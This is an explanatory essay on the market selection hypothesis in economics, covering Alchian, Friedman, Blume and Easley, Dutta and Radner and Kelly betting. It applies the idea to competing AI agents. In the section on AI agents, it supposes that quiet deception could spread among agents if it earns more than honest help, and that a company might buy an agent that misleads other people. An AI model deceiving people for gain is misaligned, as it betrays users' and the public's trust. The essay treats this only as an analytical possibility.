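# The market selection hypothesis in economics and what it implies for competition among AI agents

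## What is the market selection hypothesis, and why might it matter for AI agents?

The market selection hypothesis is the claim in economics that competition eventually removes market participants who make bad decisions and leaves those who make good ones. Applied to firms, the claim is that only those that maximize profit survive, and applied to traders in financial markets, that only those with accurate beliefs about what assets will pay survive. In both cases, participants who decide well gain capital and those who decide badly lose it, whether or not anyone understands why.

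Economists have mostly used the hypothesis to defend their own models. A standard model assumes that firms know their costs and customers perfectly and that investors have correct expectations. Real managers and investors are not much like this. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews the possible defenses. People's mistakes may cancel out when added together in supply and demand, or people may learn from experience. Market selection is the defense that still works if people never learn. On this account, those who happen to behave as if they were rational end up with the money, so the model describes the market reasonably well anyway.

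Blume and Easley credit Paul Cootner with an early and clear statement, in 1964, of how the idea applies to traders. Cootner argued that traders forecast share prices differently, and any group that consistently forecasts better than average will accumulate wealth. Its forecasts will then have more influence on the market, moving the price closer to the true value. A year later, Eugene Fama argued that enough sophisticated traders who can recognize when a share price is above its true value might prevent bubbles from forming. If this is right, prices can be accurate even though most of the people who ever traded were wrong. In *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, Blume and Easley (2010) report that the idea holds in some economies but not in others.

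### From positive profit to maximum profit

The version for firms is older and grew out of a dispute over how businesses set prices. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen used a rule of thumb based on their full costs. They ignored the textbook method, marginal analysis, in which a firm expands output until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. Economists spent much of the next decade arguing about whether this mattered. Armen Alchian, of the University of California, Los Angeles, thought both sides had missed the point. He explained why in class, but when his colleague Stephen Enke urged him to write up the argument, he dismissed it as too obvious to publish.

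Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, traces Alchian's thinking partly to his work at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force largely funded. There Alchian studied the formulas contractors used to predict the cost of building aircraft and found that the predictions were off by an average of 25 percent. If engineers with good data could be that far off, a manager could hardly calculate the most profitable course of action.

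Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began with uncertainty. Suppose a manager must choose between two projects, one with a higher average payoff but a risk of large losses, and the other with a lower but less variable payoff. Following the economist Gerhard Tintner, Alchian called it nonsensical to ask which project maximizes profit, because each has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. The manager can prefer one range to the other but can't know beforehand which project will earn more, and so can't use "maximize profit" as a rule for choosing.

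Firms that earn a profit survive, and those that make losses disappear. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success," Alchian wrote, and whether a firm makes a profit depends on which other firms it competes with. He compared this to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing.

From here, the argument no longer depends on motives. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving after the others run out of fuel, even though no traveler has any foresight. If the gas stations were on a different road, the pattern of traffic would change, even if every traveler kept to the same route. The travelers still moving were lucky, though onlookers might call them wise or efficient.

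Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who fell behind on the first toss draws level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if heirs took over the game. So we can infer little about a firm's management from the fact that it has lasted a hundred years, unless we also know how many firms started out and how large their risks were.

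Alchian argued that an economist in such a world can predict the make-up of the surviving population of firms. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he never adjusts his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labor even if no firm changed anything.

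Alchian believed that firms act with purpose, but he first treated their actions as random to see how much selection alone could explain. He then added purpose back. Real firms copy what successful firms seem to be doing, such as using customary markups and accounting ratios, and sometimes they copy badly and stumble on something better. They also experiment, though Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best possible position. He compared the experimenting firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without ever finding the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a manager cannot tell whether this year's choice was better than last year's. Selection can only work on actions that somebody has tried, and near the end of the paper Alchian warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will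 converge on the action that perfect foresight would have recommended.

Enke published a stronger conclusion the following year. He agreed that economists cannot predict what a single firm will do in the short run. But where firms compete actively rather than hold isolated monopolies, he expected only those that had managed "almost or completely, to optimize their position," through luck or skill, to survive natural selection in the long run. Economists could then make predictions about the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximize profit. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, observes that this step equated the surviving firm with the profit-maximizing firm.

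Enke's version of the hypothesis sets a stricter test than Alchian's because competition pushes prices down. Suppose a product sells for $12, and one firm can make it for $8, including a normal return on capital, while another can make it for $10. Both firms earn a profit, so both pass Alchian's test. But as the $8 firm expands and others copy it, supply grows and the price falls toward $8. Once the price reaches $8, the $10 firm loses $2 on every unit and must improve or close. If the product could also be made for $7 but nobody has discovered how, the survivors are the best of the existing firms but still don't maximize profit. Blume and Easley make the same point about the hypothesis in general, noting that selection can't favor a profit maximizer if no firm is one.

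Milton Friedman went further in a 1953 essay whose larger thesis was that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. He pointed out that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry, and that it would be silly to object that he never did the sums. Likewise, he argued, firms might act out of habit, chance or anything else, but those that happen to behave as a well-informed profit maximizer would prosper and can expand, while the others lose resources and survive only with outside money. Friedman concluded that economists may accept profit maximization largely because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival," though he gave even more weight to the assumption's record in applied work.

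These claims differ considerably in strength. Alchian's requires only that loss-making firms disappear, so it can hold in an industry full of mediocre firms. Enke's requires active competition, a long time and enough variety that some firm finds the best method or comes close. Friedman's is that economists may study the $8 industry, or the $7 one, as though every firm in it had chosen correctly from the start. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, point out that Friedman's claim combines two propositions, that non-maximizing firms lose out and that the remaining market behaves like the textbook one. The second does not automatically follow from the first, as Tjalling Koopmans had already complained in the 1950s.

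Later writers often combined the arguments under the name "the Alchian thesis." Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, objects that Alchian had carefully rejected the doctrine that now carries his name. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 survey of evolutionary thinking about firms, likewise treats Alchian's claim as much milder than Friedman's. Levallois is less sure, and reads Alchian as trusting that industries drift toward maximizing firms. That reading has some support, since Alchian did write that survival conditions may push the surviving firms toward an optimum that nobody can know. Kay's reading is still the better one, because being pushed toward an optimum is much less than reaching it, and Alchian's closing warning is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim.

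### How shares of wealth change

Alchian, Enke and Friedman made their arguments in words, without formal models. To determine whether selection works, and how fast, we need to specify what changes from one period to the next.

Selection requires lasting differences between agents, and growth that depends on those differences. The Chicago travelers satisfy both conditions because each keeps to one road. If they picked a new road at random every morning, finding fuel today would not predict finding it tomorrow, and no type of traveler would become more common. Tokumaru credits the economist Sidney Winter with stating explicitly that firms must have stable rules of behavior before competition can select among them.

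A firm's growth can depend on its performance in two ways, which Blume and Easley treat separately in their 2002 paper. A firm may fund its growth from retained earnings, the profit it reinvests instead of paying out, so a more profitable firm can expand faster. Or it may raise money from investors, who look for profitable firms. This second way depends on investors judging firms correctly, so whether badly run firms survive depends on what happens to the investors who misjudge them.

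Whichever channel is at work, the arithmetic is the same. Call the fraction of all wealth (or capital) in a market that one agent holds its *wealth share*. Then:

**next share = present share × own growth ÷ average growth**

Growth here means the factor by which wealth multiplies over one period, so 5% growth is 1.05. The average weights each agent by its current share.

Suppose two firms start with $100 million each, and one grows at 5% a year and the other at 4%. Their combined total grows by a factor of 1.045 in the first year, so the faster firm's share rises only slightly, from 50% to 0.5 × 1.05 ÷ 1.045, or 50.24%. But the advantage compounds, and the faster firm holds about 62% of the total after 50 years, 72% after 100 years, and 87% after 200 years. The slower firm's share falls below 1% after about 480 years.

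The slower firm never loses money in this example. After a century it has about fifty times its starting capital, but its share has fallen from 50% to 28%.

The average growth rate also rises slowly, from 4.5% toward 5%, as the faster firm comes to make up more of the market. A very small third firm growing at 4.6% would therefore gain share for about four decades and then begin to lose it, even though its own growth rate stayed the same. As in Alchian's race, a firm's success depends on how it compares with its competitors.

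Economists say an agent *vanishes* if its wealth share goes to zero in the long run, *survives* if it does not, and *dominates* if its share goes to one. In the example, the 4% firm vanishes and the 5% firm dominates. If both had grown at 5%, both would have survived and neither would have dominated. A firm also survives if its share fluctuates forever without going to zero. This definition of survival is stricter than Alchian's, under which the 4% firm survives because it makes a profit.

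The example also assumes that the two growth rates stay constant for centuries. In a real market, growth rates depend on prices, and prices depend on which firms are left, so the firm that grows faster today may not still do so once its competitors have shrunk.

### Why the question arises for AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, such as writing and testing a program or handling a company's purchases. Companies already compete to sell such agents, and people may increasingly let agents manage budgets, trade, or run businesses. If so, some types of agent will increase their share at the expense of others. This might be a share of money, of computing power, or of the copies in use, since developers can duplicate a design that earns well and retire one that does not.

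Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will favor selfish AI agents, at human expense. Others expect nearly the opposite, because customers want agents that do useful work and follow instructions, and will drop an agent that cheats them. *Evolution & Freedom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general argument behind this more hopeful view: what a market produces depends on what people demand, and there is no special reason why everything must end in maximizing money. The essay is not specifically about obedient AI.

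By Alchian's reasoning, markets select for realized profit, regardless of motive. Honest help will therefore spread if it earns the most, even among agents that care about no one, but if quiet deception earns more, it will spread instead, and good intentions won't protect the agents that have them.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of service to people as one. *Paid service* is a benefit to people that a buyer pays the agent or its owner to provide. *Unpaid service* is a benefit to people that nobody pays for and that leaves the agent with less money or slower growth. An agent that reads X-rays for a hospital provides paid service when it finds a tumor. It provides unpaid service if it also spends computing time, at its own expense, on the X-rays of people who have no way to pay.

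Paid and unpaid service have opposite effects under the share rule. Paid service brings in revenue, so an agent that is better at it grows faster. Unpaid service reduces growth. An agent that could grow at 5% but gives up one percentage point for the good of others grows at 4%, the same rate as the slower firm. The rule also applies to periods other than years. If those rates were monthly, the fall from 50% to 28% would take a little over eight years.

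The distinction depends on who pays, so the same act can fall into either category. If a charity or a government starts paying for the extra X-rays, they become paid service, although the agent does nothing differently. Payment also doesn't guarantee that an agent treats everyone well. A company might buy an agent that serves it faithfully by misleading other people, and the agent's obedience would then be part of the problem.

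A *human-serving agent* here means an AI agent that acts for people's good even when no one pays it to. It may earn well from many satisfied customers. The economic threat to it is a rival that does the paid work just as well, skips the unpaid work, and reinvests the savings.

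## Do profit-maximizing firms win when the argument is worked out?

Alchian's first serious critic was Edith Penrose, who later became known for her theory of how firms grow. In a 1952 article she objected to comparing firms with living things. She argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because people run them deliberately. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, adds that her objection was partly political. Penrose thought that talk of natural selection made the growth of big business look inevitable and drew attention away from public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a prize rose that a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the early buds around it.

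She also had an economic objection, which Garcia Gojon summarizes in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*. If economists can tell which firms will survive, they must know how to make a profit, but Alchian's argument began from the claim that nobody knows this. Alchian replied in 1953 that the biological analogy was only an illustration, and that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. This seems right, since anyone can see that restaurants with full tables and low costs survive, but few people know how to fill a restaurant.

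Penrose's rejoinder, the same year, was harder to answer. Selection gives the textbook result only if competition is intense, and Alchian had assumed that it would be. Firms that act at random have no particular reason to enter a profitable industry or undercut a rival. Garcia Gojon illustrates the problem with two firms that each pick one of nine combinations of inputs and products at random. If a firm loses money, a new one replaces it and picks again, while a firm that at least breaks even repeats its choice forever. Both firms end up earning the maximum in only about one run in six. In the other runs, at least one firm keeps repeating a choice that earns less, because nothing in the example pushes out a firm that breaks even.

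Tjalling Koopmans made a more constructive complaint in 1957. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he wrote that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximization, economists should "postulate that basis itself." They should model how firms grow, shrink and fail, and find out when this process leads to maximization.

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions selection would leave an industry that behaves as if its firms maximized profit. He also distinguished a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, which Alchian had treated as one. Suppose one firm always charges $12, while another always adds 50% to its costs. When costs are $8, both charge $12 and earn the same profit, so competition favors neither. If costs rise to $10, the first still charges $12, but the second charges $15. A firm that has survived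 for years may therefore have a rule that works only under the conditions of those years.

Winter doubted that selection would work fast enough to remove every firm that did not maximize profit, even if firms kept to stable rules and reinvested their profits, and at least one of them was a maximizer.

### Routines and reinvested profit

Winter later developed these ideas with Richard Nelson in *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (1982), which describes a firm as a collection of routines, or settled ways of doing things such as setting prices or deciding when to replace a machine. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning that employees can use it but could not write it all down. Routines therefore persist, and competitors copy them imperfectly. Firms also search for better routines, often because the old ones are doing badly, and what they find depends partly on luck. The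 most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest, but the industry may never reach an equilibrium.

One of their models gives the result Friedman expected. In it, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, prices are fixed, and every firm can use the same technology. Suppose two firms each spend $10 on materials and labor. One firm's routine turns them into goods worth $12, and the other's into goods worth $11. If both reinvest everything, the better firm's share of the capital rises toward 100%, as in the earlier example of firms growing at 5% and 4%.

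This result depends mostly on fixed prices. The better firm's goods sell for $12 however much it produces, so it remains the better firm. Nelson and Winter warned that in a real market, changing conditions could alter how rules rank by profit. As Blume and Easley note, Nelson and Winter did not analyze an economy in which that happens.

### When prices respond to growth

Blume and Easley analyzed such an economy in their 2002 paper. Each firm has a single owner, who can neither borrow nor invest elsewhere. The owner spends part of the firm's revenue on consumption and the rest on inputs, which become goods for sale one period later. Prices adjust each period so that people buy everything the firms have made. Some firms choose the most profitable production plan they can afford, and others follow different rules.

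Whether a firm survives depends on its return on investment and on its owner's *discount factor*, a number below one that says how much the owner values the next period relative to this one. A higher discount factor means a more patient owner. In Blume and Easley's worked examples, owners reinvest a fraction of revenue equal to their discount factor, so that

**growth = discount factor × return on investment**

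If all owners are equally patient, a firm whose return is consistently lower than a rival's vanishes. This part of the argument supports the hypothesis, because it means that a maximizer drives out a firm that has the same technology but keeps making worse choices.

However, differences in owners' patience can reverse the result. A well-run firm that earns 10% and whose owner has a discount factor of 0.95 grows by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, or 4.5% per period. A worse firm that earns 8% and whose owner has a discount factor of 0.98 grows by 5.8%. The worse firm takes over because its owner consumes less. An inefficient firm can also survive if nobody else makes its product. As the firm shrinks, its product becomes scarce and the price rises until the firm is profitable again.

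Blume and Easley give everyone the same discount factor, so that differences in patience play no role, and assume that every available technology has at least one profit-maximizing firm. If the economy reaches a steady state that is stable, or one in which all the technologies are in use, its prices and quantities are the same as in the textbook competitive market. Friedman's conclusion would follow if the economy always reached such a state, but it may not.

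Their first example has two firms and two goods that people want to use together, like nuts and bolts. From one unit of input, one firm makes 1 unit of nuts and 0.1 of bolts, while the other makes 1 unit of bolts and almost no nuts. When the supply of nuts rises by 1% relative to bolts, the price of nuts relative to bolts falls by about 4%. If the nut firm holds 53% of the capital, the firms produce the goods in the right proportions and neither firm grows or shrinks.

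If the nut firm starts with 60% of the capital, it produces too many nuts, their price collapses, and Blume and Easley's equations give the firm only 40% of the capital in the next period. Nuts are then scarce and expensive, so its share jumps to 81%, then falls to 33%. Both firms maximize profit throughout, given the capital they have, but each profitable period leaves a firm with so much capital that it overproduces in the next. The swings die out when the relative price falls by less than about 2.5% for each 1% increase in relative supply. When the price falls by more than that, the swings continue forever, first as a regular cycle and then, at larger price responses, as chaos.

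So far the economy has only made its goods in the wrong proportions. In a second example, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. This economy again has two specialists, plus two mixed firms that each make both goods. The mixed firms are inefficient because the specialists could together make more of both goods from the same inputs. With 90% of the input in the nut specialist and 10% in the bolt specialist, output would be 0.905 nuts and 0.19 bolts per unit of input. One of the mixed firms makes only 0.9 nuts and 0.15 bolts.

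Efficiency doesn't protect the specialists when prices swing. The table gives the output of the four firms in Blume and Easley's example and applies invented prices to it. Inputs cost $1 per unit. Nuts sell for $0.20 in one period and $2.00 in the next, while bolts sell for $1.70 and then $0.40. The owners reinvest everything.

| Firm | Nuts per unit of input | Bolts per unit of input | $1 after one period | $1 after two periods |
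|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut specialist | 1 | 0.1 | $0.37 | $0.75 |
| Bolt specialist | 0.05 | 1 | $1.71 | $0.86 |
| Mixed, mostly nuts | 0.9 | 0.15 | $0.44 | $0.81 |
| Mixed, mostly bolts | 0.3 | 0.7 | $1.25 | $1.10 |

The nut specialist has the best average return, losing 63% in one period and making 104% in the other. But growth compounds, so a firm that loses most of its capital has little left to invest when its good period comes. The firm that makes mostly bolts has a lower average return but ends up with more money.

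In Blume and Easley's simulations, the mixed firms gain ground as the two goods become harder to substitute for each other. Once a 1% increase in relative supply lowers the relative price by more than about 8.6%, only the mixed firms remain. An entrepreneur who then enters with the nut specialist's better technology loses everything, even when starting with a third of all the capital.

Merging the two specialists would solve the problem. At the prices in the table, a merged firm that divided its capital equally between the two methods each period would turn $1 into $1.32. Neither specialist can do this alone, because each can reinvest only in itself.

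Investors could do the same job by moving money between firms, so the failure depends partly on the assumption that nobody can invest in another owner's firm. Blume and Easley therefore add a capital market. If all investors predict prices correctly, they fund only the best firms from the start, and the market works as the textbook describes. Badly run firms never get started, so there are none for selection to eliminate.

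When some investors are wrong, a firm's survival depends on whether those investors survive. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, one investor forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were rational, while another always puts an eighth of his wealth into an inferior technology. The first investor takes over the market only if he starts with more than 99.94% of the wealth. Otherwise his share keeps moving between about 38% and 71%, and the inferior technology stays in use. His forecasts are wrong because the other investor isn't rational. An investor who also anticipated everyone else's mistakes would win in Blume and Easley's examples, but they think it unreasonable to assume that such a person exists.

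### Why the profit maximizer goes bankrupt

Unlike the nuts-and-bolts economy, the model in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) includes luck, because firms' earnings are random. An entrepreneur starts with a stock of capital. Profits add to it, losses reduce it, and the firm fails when it reaches zero. The entrepreneur chooses how much to pay out to the owners and when, and in the general version also how much risk to take.

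An entrepreneur who maximized earnings would never pay the owners anything, because every dollar kept in the firm makes failure less likely. Dutta and Radner therefore define profit as the payouts that owners can expect, with later payouts discounted at the rate of interest.

A dollar kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses and may help it earn more. Both benefits shrink as the firm accumulates capital. Above some level of capital, an extra dollar is worth more to the owner paid out than kept in the firm, so a profit-maximizing firm pays out any excess, which puts a ceiling on its capital.

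The ceiling makes the firm certain to fail eventually. Even when the firm is at the ceiling, there is some chance that a string of losses will wipe it out before it can recover. Suppose that chance is 1% each time the firm falls from the ceiling. The firm has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred such falls, and less than a 1% chance of surviving five hundred. Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time to failure is finite, however much capital the firm starts with.

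A firm with no ceiling may last forever. Suppose it pays its owners a fixed amount each year that is less than its average earnings. Let *m* be its average earnings after the payout, *y* its starting capital and *v* the variance of its yearly earnings, a measure of how much they fluctuate. Then

**probability of ever going bankrupt = e^(−2my/v)**

A business that starts with $10 million and earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, has a *v* of 4. If it pays out $0.5 million a year, *m* is 0.5 and the probability that it is ever ruined is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. Its capital tends to grow, so a fatal run of losses becomes less likely each year. If it started with $20 million, the risk would be below 1%.

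If a profit maximizer owns the same business and the interest rate is 5%, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a capital ceiling of about $8.4 million. The owner takes out $1.6 million on the first day, keeps the capital at or below the ceiling after that, and can expect the firm to last about 120 years.

The maximizer's owner still does well, because the firm's payouts have a present value of about $21.6 million. The cautious firm's payouts are worth only $9.6 million, less than the $10 million invested, so no investor who cared only about money would fund it. A less cautious firm that paid out $800,000 a year would be easier to finance, because its payouts are worth about $14 million, and it would still have a 63% chance of lasting forever.

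Investors may not fund even this firm if they can earn more elsewhere. If enough equally productive firms are looking for money, investors can insist on the highest possible return, and every firm that gets funded must maximize profit and eventually fail. Dutta and Radner think the best opportunities are usually scarcer. Suppose a very productive firm could return $1.50 in present value for every dollar invested, but there are few such firms and the going return is $1.20. Its entrepreneur can give investors $1.20 and use the remaining 30 cents to build up a reserve. The market would force every firm to maximize profit only if rivals could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit.

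New firms don't change the conclusion, because maximizers keep failing while some of the cautious firms never do. But cautious firms may take a very long time to become the majority. Suppose that each year nine maximizers start, each with an expected life of 120 years, along with one cautious firm that will never fail. The number of maximizers levels off at around 1,080, so the cautious firms need about 1,080 years to catch up, and few industries stay the same for that long.

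Dutta and Radner's result is also about the number of firms, whereas vanishing and dominating, as defined earlier, depend on shares of wealth. A maximizer's owners take money out throughout its life, and when it fails they still have that money or have spent it. The two measures can favor different types of firm. Dutta and Radner mention an earlier model, by Dutta and Sundaram, in which firms that aim to survive come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth.

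Payouts also explain the disagreement with Nelson and Winter, who use "profit" to mean earnings. A firm that maximizes earnings and reinvests them will outgrow its rivals, while one that maximizes the value of its payouts stops growing when it reaches the ceiling. Takeovers might reduce this difference, since a buyer could acquire a firm that hoards capital and pay out the excess. Dutta and Radner expect the threat of a takeover to limit hoarding but not end it, because takeovers are expensive.

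Luck can also distort selection in industries where nobody hoards. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on skill and luck. Luck in the model tends to persist and is occasionally extreme. Over time, very good results become more likely to reflect luck than skill, and selection can favor less skilled firms.

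For cautious firms to take over, some entrepreneurs must want to hold more capital than profit maximization calls for. Oprea (2014), in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, tested whether people do. Participants controlled a cash account that moved up or down at random five times a second, with upward moves slightly more likely. They set a ceiling, and the computer paid them whatever rose above it. Participants whose account reached zero were bankrupt for the rest of the round. Each round ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account disappeared. The instructions emphasized that participants earned money only from the payments they had already received.

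In one version, the most profitable ceiling also gave the account a good chance of surviving, and participants moved decisively toward it. In the other, profit and survival conflicted. The best ceiling was 7, but participants kept far too much cash in the account and didn't learn to stop.

Oprea shows in a supplement that ordinary caution about money can't explain this. Only the cash in the account was at risk, since a run of losses or the end of the round could destroy it. A participant who disliked uncertain earnings should therefore have set a ceiling below 7, and an extremely cautious one should have set it at zero, taken the money and gone bankrupt immediately. The typical participant could have earned more on average, with less risk, by lowering the ceiling. Oprea concludes that many people have a bias toward survival itself. Changing the feedback, the parameters and the framing did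 not remove this bias.

The experiment makes Dutta and Radner's assumption more believable, because participants hoarded cash even though it cost them real money and they had dozens of rounds to learn not to. It doesn't test selection, since bankrupt participants started again in the next round.

### When a firm has only a few rivals

The argument so far has assumed that no firm tries to influence prices. In a market with few firms, each one's output noticeably affects the price the others receive. A firm can then get ahead of its rivals by reducing their profits more than its own. Mark Schaffer made this point in *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989).

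Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone, so both are maximizing profit.

Now one of them raises its output to 6. Total output is 10, the price falls to 2, and the firm's profit drops from 16 to 12. But its rival, still producing 4, earns only 8. If firms grow by reinvesting what they earn, the firm that gave up a quarter of its profit grows faster than its rival.

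The rival can't fix this by maximizing its own profit. Against a firm producing 6, it earns the most by cutting output to 3, which raises the price to 3. It then earns 9, one more than before, while the aggressive firm earns 18. Both firms receive the same price for each unit, so at any price above zero, the firm that produces more earns more.

The race stops when both firms produce 6 and the price is zero, which equals their cost. A firm that cut its output to 5 would raise the price to 1 and earn 5, but its rival would earn 6. Economists call a population *evolutionarily stable* if a small number of agents of another type cannot take it over. Two firms producing 6 each are stable in this sense. Two firms producing 4 each are not, even though each earns 16 instead of nothing.

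Fernando Vega-Redondo extended the argument in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997). In his model, several identical firms copy whichever output earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally one tries a different output at random. When these experiments are rare, the industry spends nearly all its time at the output where price equals cost. This is the textbook competitive outcome, even though there may be only a few firms and none of them calculates which output would maximize its profit.

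The argument depends on firms competing for capital or imitators with others in the same market. Suppose investors instead compare firms across many separate markets, and in most of them both firms produce 4 and earn 16. The aggressive firm earns only 12, so it earns more than its rival but less than most firms in other markets. The effect also disappears when a market has thousands of firms, because one firm's output then hardly changes the price. A firm does better than its rivals there by maximizing its own profit.

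### Which versions of the hypothesis stand

These models support almost all of Alchian's modest claim. In all of them, a firm that keeps losing money eventually disappears unless an outsider keeps paying its bills. Dutta and Radner add that a firm can also disappear after averaging good profits for a century.

Enke's stronger claim, that active competition leaves only firms at or near maximum profit, holds under particular conditions. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) proves a version in which firms make no rational decisions. One firm enters the industry each period, whether or not entry is profitable. It picks an output at random and never changes it, and its costs and the demand for its product are also random. It leaves when its accumulated wealth falls below zero. Each firm that stays takes some demand from the others, so prices fall as the industry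 fills up. If entry costs are low and each firm is tiny relative to the market, the firms that survive in the long run are almost certain to be ones that happened to pick an output at or very near the profit-maximizing level. They must also have the best technology and the most favorable demand, so firms that picked the right output but have higher costs fail.

The steady stream of entrants supplies the competition that Penrose said Alchian had merely assumed, and that Garcia Gojon's two firms lacked. Luo's other assumptions rule out problems that arise elsewhere. Surviving firms never expand, so they can't overshoot as the nut and bolt makers do. Their earnings don't fluctuate randomly after entry, so a sound firm can't fail through a run of bad luck. No firm is large enough to gain by making the market less profitable for the others.

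Friedman's two-part claim fails as a general rule because either part can be true without the other. In Blume and Easley's first example, every firm maximizes profit but the market never settles. In Vega-Redondo's model, the price is exactly the competitive one, but every firm could earn more by producing less, so none is maximizing profit.

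## Do traders with accurate beliefs take the wealth of the others?

The fate of a badly run firm can depend on whether the investors who misjudge it keep their money. Cootner expected wealth to flow to the better forecasters. To check this, economists needed a model that specifies what traders can bet on, how they divide their bets, and how much of their wealth they spend.

### Betting at the true probabilities

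The simplest assets pay out in only one event. Suppose every season is either wet or dry. A wet claim pays $1 if the season is wet and nothing if it is dry, and a dry claim does the reverse. Economists call such assets Arrow securities, after Kenneth Arrow.

Real assets usually pay in several events, but traders can often combine them to make the same bet. If a bond pays $1 in any season and a share pays $1 only in a dry one, a trader can buy the bond and sell the share short, which means selling a borrowed share and owing the lender whatever it pays. She then has $1 in a wet season and nothing in a dry one, just as if she had bought a wet claim. Markets are complete when traders can build a claim on every event in this way.

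Now suppose that the true chance of a wet season is 0.6, and that a trader divides all the money she invests between the two claims. If she stakes a fraction *a* on wet claims, which cost *p* each, while dry claims cost 1 − *p*, then each dollar becomes *a*/*p* dollars in a wet season and (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*) dollars in a dry one. Her wealth compounds from season to season, so what counts in the long run is the average logarithm of these growth factors:

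**average log growth = 0.6 × ln(*a*/*p*) + 0.4 × ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*))**

This is largest when *a* is 0.6, whatever the price. A higher price for wet claims reduces what each dollar buys by the same proportion for every stake, so it doesn't change the best division. The general rule, called the *Kelly rule*, is to divide the money among the possible events in proportion to their true probabilities. John Kelly published it in 1956 for gambling at fixed odds.

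If wet claims cost $0.55, a trader who wanted the highest expected return would put everything into them. She would expect to gain about 9% a season, compared with 1% under the Kelly rule. But the first dry season would leave her with nothing, and her chance of lasting ten seasons is 0.6%.

### The wealth of two traders compared

Suppose Ana correctly believes that the chance of a wet season is 0.6, while Ben believes it is 0.5. Each starts with $100 and "bets their beliefs," so Ana spends $60 on wet claims and $40 on dry ones, while Ben spends $50 on each. Together they spend $110 on wet claims and $90 on dry ones. There are 200 claims of each kind, so the prices are $0.55 and $0.45. A wet season leaves Ana with $109.09 and Ben with $90.91. A dry season leaves her with $88.89 and him with $111.11.

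In general, a trader's next wealth is

**present wealth × savings rate × fraction staked on the event that occurred ÷ price of that event**

The savings rate is the fraction of wealth that the trader reinvests instead of consuming. Since both traders pay the same price, it cancels when we divide Ben's wealth by Ana's:

**next ratio = present ratio × (Ben's savings rate ÷ Ana's) × (Ben's stake ÷ Ana's stake on the event that occurred)**

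If Ana and Ben save at the same rate, each wet season multiplies Ben's wealth relative to Ana's by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and each dry season multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Ben gains more in a dry season than he loses in a wet one, but there are more wet seasons, and after six wet and four dry ones his relative wealth is down to 82% of its starting level.

To find the long-run trend for any pair of traders, we need a measure of how far a trader's stakes are from the true probabilities. That measure is *relative entropy*. For each event, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the trader's stake, then average these logarithms using the true probabilities. For Ben this gives

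**0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201**

Ana's relative entropy is zero because her stakes match the truth exactly, and any other division gives a positive number. The average growth of the log of Ben's wealth relative to Ana's is then

**ln(Ben's savings rate ÷ Ana's) + Ana's relative entropy − Ben's relative entropy**

With equal savings rates this is −0.0201 per season, so Ben's relative wealth halves about every 34 seasons. Ben still has about an 18% chance of being ahead through luck after 100 seasons, but less than a 0.1% chance after 1,000.

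With equal savings rates, the ratio formula is Bayes' rule with wealth shares in place of probabilities. Bayes' rule is a formula from statistics for revising the odds between two theories when new evidence arrives. It multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the probabilities of that evidence under the two theories. Someone who at first thought Ana and Ben equally likely to be right would put the chance of a wet season at 0.55, which is the market price. After one wet season, that person would put the probability that Ana is right at 54.5%, which is now her share of the wealth. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, conclude that in this example "the market is a Bayesian learner."

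The market price can reflect only its traders' beliefs. Suppose a trader who believes 0.65 takes Ana's place and holds two-thirds of the wealth, while Ben holds one-third. The price of a wet claim is then $0.60, equal to the true probability. But 0.65 is closer to the truth than Ben's 0.5, so the new trader's share of the wealth tends toward 100%. Selection therefore moves the price toward $0.65, making it less accurate in this case.

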